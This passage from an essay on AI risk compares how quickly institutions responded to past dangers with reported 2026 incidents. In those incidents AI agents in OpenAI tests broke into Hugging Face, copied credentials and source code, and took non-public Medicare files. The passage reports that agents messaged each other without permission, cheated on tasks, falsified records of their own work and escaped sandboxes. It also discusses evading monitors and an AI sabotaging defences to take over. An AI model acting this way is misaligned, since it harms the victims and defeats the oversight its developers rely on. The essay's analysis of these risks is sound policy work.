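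People's most important advantage is probably technology that they can buy or copy. Menelik had to import rifles, but people will already own and operate AI systems, and can use them to find software flaws, monitor other AIs or design vaccines. This would help them keep pace with AI that progresses faster than human institutions can learn. It would also make them dependent on systems whose aims they may not be able to check. In the worst of Shulman's scenarios, the hostile AIs have already subverted all the others, so any AI that people ask for help is hostile too.

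Rifles from Italy worked equally well against Italians, but an AI would be more like a hired army, which can change sides. At Plassey in 1757, the ruler of Bengal had perhaps 50,000 soldiers against about 3,000 under the British East India Company. His commander Mir Jafar, whom he relied on despite doubting him, had made a secret agreement with the Company and held back a large part of the army. Governments could avoid that mistake by testing AI systems before depending on them, provided the systems didn't recognise the tests.

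## How quickly do institutions respond to new dangers?

Japan took 52 years to catch up with the powers that had forced open its ports. Modern institutions can respond much faster, but how fast depends on whether one measures the time to detect a danger, to decide what to do, or for the decision to take effect. A government may detect a danger within days and still argue about it for years.

People who debate AI often cite the damage to the ozone layer, the Covid-19 pandemic and the European Union's AI Act. Optimists and pessimists use the same cases, usually by citing different time intervals.

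### The ozone layer

Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as refrigerator coolants, and later put them in spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. By then CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years, though for most of that time nobody had thought to look for the problem.

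The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but there was no international limit. In May 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had marked them as suspect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987, and agreed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened this to a near-total ban. The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

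Optimists point out that chemists used theory to identify the danger, and that governments signed the treaty before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Pessimists reply that the treaty came 13 years after the warning, even though conditions were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest of them could expect to profit from substitutes. The delay was tolerable mainly because the damage built up over decades.

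Chlorine also reacts with ozone in the same way whatever governments decide. The people who broke the rules were the closest thing to an opponent that adapts. Emissions of one banned CFC began to rise again around 2012, but scientists didn't report the rise until 2018, even though the evasion was fairly crude and a worldwide monitoring network was in place. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

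### Covid-19

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna had a vaccine design two days later and gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March. Britain authorised a different vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken about four years.

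Testing took up most of the 326 days. Faster thinking would hardly have shortened the final trial, because the researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Pfizer announced its main result on 9 November. Forethought points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held an important meeting about a month later, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, nine days after Britain.

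The notice rule explains only part of that month. Pfizer didn't apply until 20 November, because the FDA wanted more safety data, and the agency's staff used the wait to check the results themselves. But fixed schedules matter more as other steps get faster. The American decision came 32 days after Pfizer's announcement, about a tenth of the time since the genome was published. If AI had cut the earlier work from 303 days to seven, the same 32 days would have been more than four-fifths of the total.

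Delivering Covid-19 vaccines took longer than authorising them. By the end of 2021, about half the world's people had received a full first course, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received at least one dose. Optimists cite the 326 days to authorisation, or the two days Moderna needed to design its vaccine, while pessimists note that about 1.5 million people had died of confirmed Covid-19 before Britain authorised a vaccine.

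The World Health Organization named the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 26 November 2021, and Britain authorised the first vaccine adapted to it on 15 August 2022. By then a newer form of Omicron had displaced the one the vaccine targeted. The virus adapted through chance mutations that got past people's immunity, whereas an intelligent opponent could study the vaccine and look for a way round it.

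### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. Bans on a few uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Many of the duties on high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, still don't apply.

The original proposal for the EU's AI Act contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while legislators were still working on the text, and they then added rules for such models. One of these, Article 55, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Fortune (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in general and two days for the most severe incidents. On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident involving a hijacked German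 wiki, but wouldn't say when it had received the report. The United States had no law that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

Both sides can use this history. The EU added a reporting duty by changing its bill halfway through the process, and the duty was in place before OpenAI's agents caused trouble in 2026. But it took effect 51 months after the bill was first proposed, and companies had replaced their leading models several times by then.

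The companies the Act regulates can adapt too, by lobbying or redesigning their products, but the law can still reach them because they have offices and customers, and money that a court can take. An AI that had escaped its developer's control might have none of these. The law can influence such an AI only indirectly, through what it requires developers to do before the AI escapes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

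The incidents of 2026 give the first real measurements of how quickly people respond when AI systems act against their wishes. In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks earlier. In its August technical report, OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised how much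 the agents were communicating with one another.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers, copied four private collections of source code, and obtained passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. When the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had told the police but did not know who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

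OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert inside OpenAI led responders to begin shutting down the tests within six hours. On 20 July they found evidence that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and they told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

OpenAI's staff had seen relevant behaviour about 46 days before the attack and had investigated a serious compromise six days before it, so detection was not the main failure. They treated each sign as a technical fault to repair and decided that the tests could continue. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have prompted an earlier response.

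### The Medicare portal

The second case went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and copied non-public files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that these included aggregate figures and internal files, and that the government doesn't believe the agent reached any personal data.

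OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days later. It was reviewing old training runs because of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. It notified the Australian government about 29 days later, on 10 September.

The notice then moved slowly through the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about it the following week. Cyprus Mail's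 *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his complaint about the delay and reports that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that it had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. By 10 November the government had accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents. Ministers hoped to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027.

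### Hours for the agents, weeks for people

The table divides the five cases into the same stages. The divisions are approximate because people often start acting on a danger before they fully understand it.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | More than 40 years from the first sales of CFCs to the warning | 13 years to the treaty | About 80 years to the expected recovery over Antarctica |
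| Covid-19 | Weeks from the first known cases to the genome | 11 months to the first vaccine authorisation, mostly for testing | Another year to vaccinate half the world |
| EU AI Act | No single date | 39 months from proposal to law | Incomplete after more than two years |
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the attack until OpenAI linked it to its agents | Notice to Hugging Face the same day | Tests fully blocked by the same day |
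| Medicare portal | 54 days until OpenAI noticed | 29 days until it told the government | 5 days to confirm the flaw, with a new law planned for 2027 |

People responded to the two AI incidents far faster than to the older dangers. A single company can stop a test without a treaty or a vaccination campaign. Passing new laws in response is still taking months or years.

The agents worked on a timescale of minutes and hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 50 agents joined their main message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to the board, an average of more than nine a minute for five days. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

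Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the attackers over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later corrected the length of the campaign. If all the actions took place between 11 and 13 July, the attackers averaged about four a minute.

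According to OpenAI's log, the agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 GMT on 11 July. They were running their own commands there eleven and a half hours later, and had copied source code within about 44 hours. OpenAI took roughly five times as long to find out that the agents were its own. In the Medicare case, the agent got into the portal and retrieved the data between about four and five in the morning, and the government received notice 83 days later.

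The amount of work matters as well as the time. METR describes the agents' records as often many millions of tokens long. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as a researcher's working day. At that rate, if each of the 1,200 agents produced five million tokens, their combined output would equal about 12,000 days of work, or fifty working years. This estimate is very rough, because the five million is assumed and the records include text the agents read as well as text they wrote. The agents also put much of their effort into cheating on impossible tasks.

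A fixed delay is more harmful when the danger is growing quickly. Something that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a delay of D days. In the 29 days that OpenAI took to notify Australia, a danger that doubled every month would have roughly doubled, while one that doubled every week would have grown about 18-fold. The agents in these incidents didn't multiply in this way, since OpenAI had launched the copies itself, but an AI that could copy itself to new computers might.

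Deadlines such as Europe's can shorten only the part of the delay that comes after a company notices an incident. If OpenAI had told Australia within 15 days of discovering the Medicare access, the total delay would have fallen from 83 days to 69. A two-day limit would have reduced it to 56. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the access.

### Does the record justify optimism?

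Optimists can fairly answer that people found both incidents, contained them and changed their practices. Hugging Face's staff detected the attack without a warning from OpenAI, and an AI model whose workings are openly available helped them end it. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack and later paused some of its other training. It now monitors models in real time during tests, which helped it alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. OpenAI had waited about a month in the Medicare case.

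Companies have also searched extensively for older incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, at a cost of more than half a million US dollars a day. It had notified over 100 organisations around the world. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face incident and found no similar cases on Australian government websites. These companies learned in months, compared with the 13 years governments took to agree on CFCs.

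This record is biased because response times can be measured only for incidents that somebody discovers. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI found the breach only because the much larger attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search. An AI that caused only one inconspicuous breach might not have prompted any search.

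It is also unclear how much human action did to end the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's staff with stopping the activity on their systems. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and did not know why. If the runs ended because they reached a preset limit, the attack might have lasted longer without that limit.

### Would more capable agents have left the same traces?

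People discovered these agents partly because the agents were careless. They used an internal service so heavily that it stopped working, which led responders to the compromise on 5 July. They also stored stolen credentials where investigators could find them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same attack. The agents also wrote tens of thousands of messages that people could later recover and read.

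Some of the agents tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. It saw no agent succeed in editing or deleting a record afterwards, but could not rule this out. It studied a copy of the message board from 20 July, and by then agents had gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to make such changes feasible.

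METR accepts that sufficiently successful tampering might have been impossible to detect from the transcripts. It doubts that this happened, because it found only crude experiments and would have expected to see some attempts between those and a perfect deception. This is a good argument about the agents of July 2026, but it would be weaker for a more capable system, which might need fewer attempts or might practise where nobody was recording.

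Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying to the investigators, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR published its findings 44 days after the attack ended, and thinks the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

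Better detection may not require people to read faster. OpenAI did not use the automatic reviewer from its commercial products during the tests, but later ran it on some of the records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If the reviewer had been running and could have stopped the agents without a person's approval, the first response could have come within minutes of a suspicious action instead of days later. It might have been less effective against agents that knew how it worked and had learned to avoid whatever it flagged.

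## What can be prepared before such an AI exists?

Some preparation is as easy as using a tool that already exists, such as the automatic reviewer that OpenAI left out of its cybersecurity tests. Other measures, such as building vaccine factories or negotiating a treaty, take years. People can't do everything at once, so they need a way to decide what has to start now.

### What can wait for better AI?

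William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought accept the argument that work can wait for a superintelligence, but only for some problems. The argument, which would apply to nearly everything, is that if developers build a superintelligence that does what people want (researchers call such an AI "aligned"), people can ask it to solve their other problems, and if developers fail, those problems will hardly matter. For example, there is little point in spending more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon search far faster, because the extra effort would make a difference only until that AI arrived.

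By the test they propose, any other problem can't wait if it will arise before any AI can help with it, or if a good way of dealing with it will disappear before then. Options can disappear because early decisions set precedents. Countries are setting rules on autonomous weapons now, for example, and the last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Other options need a long lead time. Officials take years to train, treaties take years to negotiate, and political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, so superintelligent advice would not speed these things up much.

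An option can also disappear once people know who has won. Suppose the United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will leave the other 20% of the resulting power and resources. Forethought argues that a guaranteed 20% is worth more than a 20% chance of everything. If the value of resources grew with their square root, the guaranteed share would be worth √20, or about 4.5, and the 20% chance would be worth 0.2 × √100, or 2. A country that had already won would have no reason to sign, because signing would reduce its share from 100% to 80%.

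Designing a vaccine against a new disease can mostly wait, since Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in 2020 and better AI should be faster still. But the factories to make the vaccine and the staff to give the injections need to be prepared in advance, because they take years to put in place, and an AI that could help somebody create a virus might arrive before one that could help much with a vaccination campaign.

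Defences against a hostile superintelligence clearly can't be safely left for an aligned AI to develop later, because there might not be one in that conflict.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Many safety measures are meant to control which AI systems exist and who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gets harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. Governments would struggle to supervise every developer able to build a given model, and would have to restrict useful work along with dangerous work.

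Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more work on adaptation, meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from a given AI ability. They describe a sequence in which somebody develops an ability, it spreads, a person or an AI uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation addresses the last three steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more expensive, defence stops that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For example, a weapons manufacturer worried about fraudulent emails could hide its employees' contact details, restrict access to its most sensitive files, and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief would gain less.

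The table gives some of their suggestions for two larger dangers.

| | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders, better detection of intruders | Limits on automating important decisions until AI systems have proved trustworthy |
| Defend | AI that finds and repairs flaws, networks for sharing information about attacks | Human approval of important decisions, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
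| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the electricity grid | Removing harmful AI systems from their posts, shared reports of incidents |

Several imperfect layers can together give good protection. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halved the risk independently, only an eighth of it would remain. In accidents, the layers often do fail roughly independently, but an intelligent attacker would look for a way to make all three fail together, such as stealing the password of an administrator who controls both the alarms and the backups.

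The remedy for loss of control is the weakest entry in the table. Bernardi and colleagues compare it to competition authorities stepping in when companies harm consumers. A competition authority can do that because courts and police support it, but people who had lost control of AI might no longer be able to remove it. Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes existing efforts of this kind as "uneven and largely untested".

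### Preparing laboratories and governments

An intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, so Chan and colleagues want governments to see what is happening there. Companies would report how much AI contributes to their research, how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they decide to give internal systems more responsibility. Outside evaluators could also test models before a company used them internally, or work permanently inside the company, as American inspectors do at nuclear power stations. Such an inspector at OpenAI might have recognised that the unauthorised messages of May 2026 were more than a technical fault, but this would have helped only if the inspector also had the authority to stop the tests.

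Emergency plans settle in advance who will decide, on what evidence, and what will happen next. Chan and colleagues want governments to write them for loss of control, international crises and sudden unemployment, and to rehearse them in war games. Officials could also agree procedures with data-centre operators for pausing particular research jobs. Forethought suggests defining a trigger, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers, because a series of modest advances might never alarm anyone. Anthropic found it difficult to judge whether its research had doubled in speed, which suggests that a plan should use several indicators and not require certainty. Some preparations are mundane, such as staffing an emergency inbox, which would have kept OpenAI's notice of the Medicare breach from going unread.

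Governments could also use AI to make decisions faster. According to Forethought, in early 2025 civil servants in sensitive areas in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments could change their purchasing and secrecy rules, arrange secure access to future models and start training staff. AI advisers could then check arguments, forecast the effects of a policy and draft options, though people would still need time to agree. Officials might also ignore good advice, since they already choose advisers partly for loyalty. Relying on AI advice would be dangerous if the AI had bad aims. Comparing answers from several developers' models would help, but models trained in similar ways could have the same fault.

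Checks on power need attention because they work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else. Chan and colleagues, who make this point, suggest giving different branches of government and civil society their own AI tools, publishing the rules that government AI systems follow, and requiring those systems to obey the law. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also spread data centres and chip-making across democratic countries. These measures mainly target people who might use AI to seize power, but they could also hinder a hostile AI. If one leader could run a country's police and army through machines, an AI that deceived or replaced that leader could do the same. Pizarro similarly gained control over much of the Inca state by capturing its ruler, Atahualpa.

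People can harden infrastructure, for example with offline backups, without predicting much about AI. A hospital generator works no matter what cut off the electricity, provided an attacker can't reach it through the same network. Such measures would be useful even if AI changes society as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They cost money in years when nothing goes wrong, but Forethought compares preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts.

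### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin wants people to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Bitcoinist gives the full name of his programme as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". He wants protection to be decentralized because a single powerful protector could become a danger itself, or an AI could take it over.

Buterin's reply to the AI 2027 scenario applies the idea to the scenario's most lethal step, the release of quietly spreading biological weapons. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could reduce the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warning of infection threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, within the 10- to 20-fold range that he thinks is achievable and could even be exceeded. He thinks this would stop every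 existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles.

That holds only towards the top of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 15 others. An 18-fold reduction would cut this to about 0.8, so outbreaks would die out, but a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.5, and the disease would keep spreading. The 18-fold figure also assumes cleaner air everywhere. If half of all infections happened in places without it, the fourfold reduction from cleaner air would shrink to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6-fold, and the total reduction would fall from 18-fold to about sevenfold. A designed virus might also spread more easily than measles.

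Buterin accepts that few of these measures could be in place soon at today's pace. But in AI 2027, the leading AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar panels by 2030, so he thinks that, to be consistent, the scenario should also let the second-best AI fit lamps, filters and sensors in buildings by then. The defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position would have something to lose, and a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

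He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI to find flaws before they release a program, which should favour defenders in the long run. A loyal AI running on a person's own device could help them resist manipulation. Giving everyone such an assistant would take a long time, but politicians, civil servants and key programmers could have one much sooner.

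Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, agrees that armour is better where it is possible. But in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AIs themselves have to be trustworthy.

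Buterin says his argument also depends on three conditions. The hostile AI must not already control the local authorities responsible for physical security, it must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. His estimates matter most if power is still divided when the conflict begins.

### Why defence keeps up in some fields and not in others

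Software gives defenders some unusual advantages. AI can write a repair much faster than a person could, and anyone can copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost. Defence might therefore keep pace with attack, except where human procedures slow it down. Chan and colleagues cite Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted attackers, human defenders* (2025) on these delays, which it discusses for organisations at the "trailing edge". A small hospital, for example, might have to test a repair on old equipment, find a time to shut it down, and wait for its only technician.

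Publishing a repair can increase the danger for organisations that are slow to install it. In the TechTarget article *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, says that a published repair gives attackers "a complete blueprint" for exploiting the flaw. Attackers with good AI could use that blueprint almost immediately.

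Defenders also have to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws and its developers have a 90% chance of repairing each. The chance that none remains is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Raising the chance of each repair to 99% raises that figure to only about 61%. AI that finds nearly every flaw would therefore help defenders far more than AI that finds most of them. Dividing a system into isolated parts also helps, so that one remaining flaw doesn't give an attacker access to everything.

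Biological defence is slower because a vaccine, unlike a virus, doesn't spread by itself. AI could shorten the design work, but testing, manufacture and delivery would still cause most of the delay, as they did with Covid-19.

Faster vaccines are therefore only part of the answer. Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps work without anyone knowing which virus is coming, so people can install them years beforehand, though somebody has to pay for them before there is an emergency. The order in which AI abilities appear also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that models with dangerous biological skills could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

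### A trial run with software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them without human help. When it announced the model, Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It kept the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

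Project Glasswing's first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Finding flaws turned out to be easy. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (updated 22 May 2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in a previous version, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical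 software flaws*.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse these projects' code, and the projects often depend on a few volunteers. The table combines the May figures from Help Net Security and Techzine.

| Open-source flaws by late May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
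| Serious findings that Anthropic and six security firms had checked | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | About 1,590 |
| Serious flaws disclosed to the projects | 530 |
| Serious flaws repaired | 75 |

The model's reports were mostly right, but people could not process them quickly enough. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and Techzine reports that some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures. Far fewer flaws reach volunteers than the model finds, because somebody has to confirm and explain each one first. Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws quickly but repairing them slowly created new risks in the meantime.

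The gap between findings and fixes was still wide in the autumn. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public record of disclosures. By early September the model had produced 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 appeared in the record, and developers had fixed 202. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's November count of 217 fixes, seven months after the launch.

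These counts understate the project's success. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws, so the total of 217 can't include all of the partners' repairs to their own products. The findings also include minor and unconfirmed flaws, and Anthropic didn't update the public record from late May until about the start of September. Large companies with their own security teams seem to have benefited much more than open-source projects. A separate Anthropic tool, which used a model already on sale, helped business customers repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Techzine. AI can evidently speed up repairs where an organisation owns the code and has staff ready to approve the changes.

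The security specialist Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project a fantastic PR move, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic won't release the details needed to check its claims. Mozilla's results suggest a large improvement, but only over an older Anthropic model. Techzine reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, which is some independent evidence that it was ahead. But if Schneier is right, attackers may already have had similar tools, and the defenders' head start was small from the beginning.

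The evidence on how quickly others caught up is indirect. In July, about three months after the announcement, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so at least one other developer had models that could attack a real company. Edwards and Emberson (2026), whom Chan and colleagues cite, put the general lag between the best closed models and those anyone can download at four months. If the same lag applied to hacking, comparable abilities would have been freely available by about August. Meanwhile, Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic released a successor in November that was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment.

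A head start protects only the organisations that install repairs before it ends. Three or four months was enough for Mozilla, but not for most of the open-source flaws to be repaired. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance predicted that attackers would gain disproportionately because existing repair procedures "were not built for this environment" (IT Brew, *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare*, 2026). A similar programme would probably achieve more if it paid for people to check and install repairs before the model produced thousands of findings.

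### Would any of this stop a hostile superintelligence?

Many of these measures seem better suited to stopping a criminal who uses AI, or an AI not much more capable than the people guarding it. Bernardi and colleagues' cyber example concerns attacks by small terrorist groups, and Chan and colleagues propose better medical countermeasures as a defence against malicious groups outside government. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the researcher Abram Demski argues that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method of attack than any people had thought of.

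Demski also objects that the best AIs in AI 2027 are all on the same side, so the defensive technology would have to come from them. If one particular defence would prevent a takeover, they could fail to develop it, or could supply a version that didn't work.

Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that an AI might find such sabotage hard to hide. Employees could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI had left out a very good idea, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and its developers could train it to stop. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could run plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that threatened its plans. Some employees would become suspicious, but they would struggle to convince the others that the neglect was deliberate.

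Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought that employees could make a substantial difference if the whole company took part in the checking. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI. Their disagreement is largely about whether the people in charge would be suspicious enough to check. Davidson's method also has a technical limit. Human experts can notice a missing idea only if they can think of it themselves, so the method should work best on AI that is not yet far ahead of them.

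One good reason to finish defences early is that a hostile superintelligence could not secretly weaken the design of an air filter that people had installed before it existed. It could still tamper with equipment connected to a network, so simple, standalone equipment is safer than a complex system under central control. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to find another way to win, and an air filter protects only against airborne threats.

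Preparation could still be worthwhile because the first AI to attempt a takeover may not be a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were careless and left a lot of evidence. Better monitoring and isolated networks could stop many systems like them, and each failed attempt would give people a warning and something to study. But a patient AI would wait until it expected to win, so failures by reckless systems would reveal little about it.

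How much time people would gain by forcing a patient AI to wait depends on the pace of progress. Suppose good defences required an AI to become four times as capable before an attack would succeed, and capability grew in step with software quality in Chan and colleagues' model. At the present rate of 4.5 months per doubling, the two doublings would take nine months. Late in an intelligence explosion, when each doubling took about two weeks, they would take only about a month.

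## Would slowing AI development help?

A slowdown that kept AI progress from accelerating would give people more time to finish their defences, and each defence would delay a patient AI for longer.

### What the extra time would buy

People who want a slowdown say it would give safety researchers time to look for reliable ways to give an AI good aims and to check that it has them. Companies would secure their systems against thieves and the AI itself. Governments would write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another. Voters would have longer to decide what they want. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that two-thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and argues that the eventual rules will depend on what voters understand and ask for.

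Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, explained in an interview with Reed (2026) why safety research may need the time a slowdown would provide. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on a model called Sparrow, which had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After the team trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would readily write racist verse. Irving expects a similar failure when models pass human ability, because all the evidence about their behaviour comes from weaker models. DeepMind could retrain Sparrow, but a serious failure in a superintelligence might be impossible to undo.

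Daniel Kokotajlo says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a clever AI with bad aims might hide them until it no longer needed to. Developers might also have to abandon training runs and start again several times on the way to superintelligence, and the safer methods may be slower. He thinks a few months would probably not be enough, and he isn't sure that a decade would be.

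Extra time helps only if people can use it to prepare. Suppose, for illustration, that preparation needs four years of work and the dangerous AI will arrive in two. The table shows what a two-year delay would achieve under different assumptions.

| Situation | AI arrives after | Work finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2 years | 2 years' worth of 4 |
| Delay, with work at full pace throughout | 4 years | 4 years' worth of 4 |
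| Delay, with work at half pace in the extra two years | 4 years | 3 years' worth of 4 |
| Delay, but a quarter of the work needs the delayed AI | 4 years | 3 years' worth of 4 |

Preparation could fall to half its pace if a slowdown made the danger seem less urgent and governments stopped funding the work. The problem is harder to fix if the final year's work consists of testing the dangerous AI itself, because a ten-year delay in building it would still leave that work undone. Developers would have to build the AI, keep it isolated, and pause again before using it widely.

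### Now or later?

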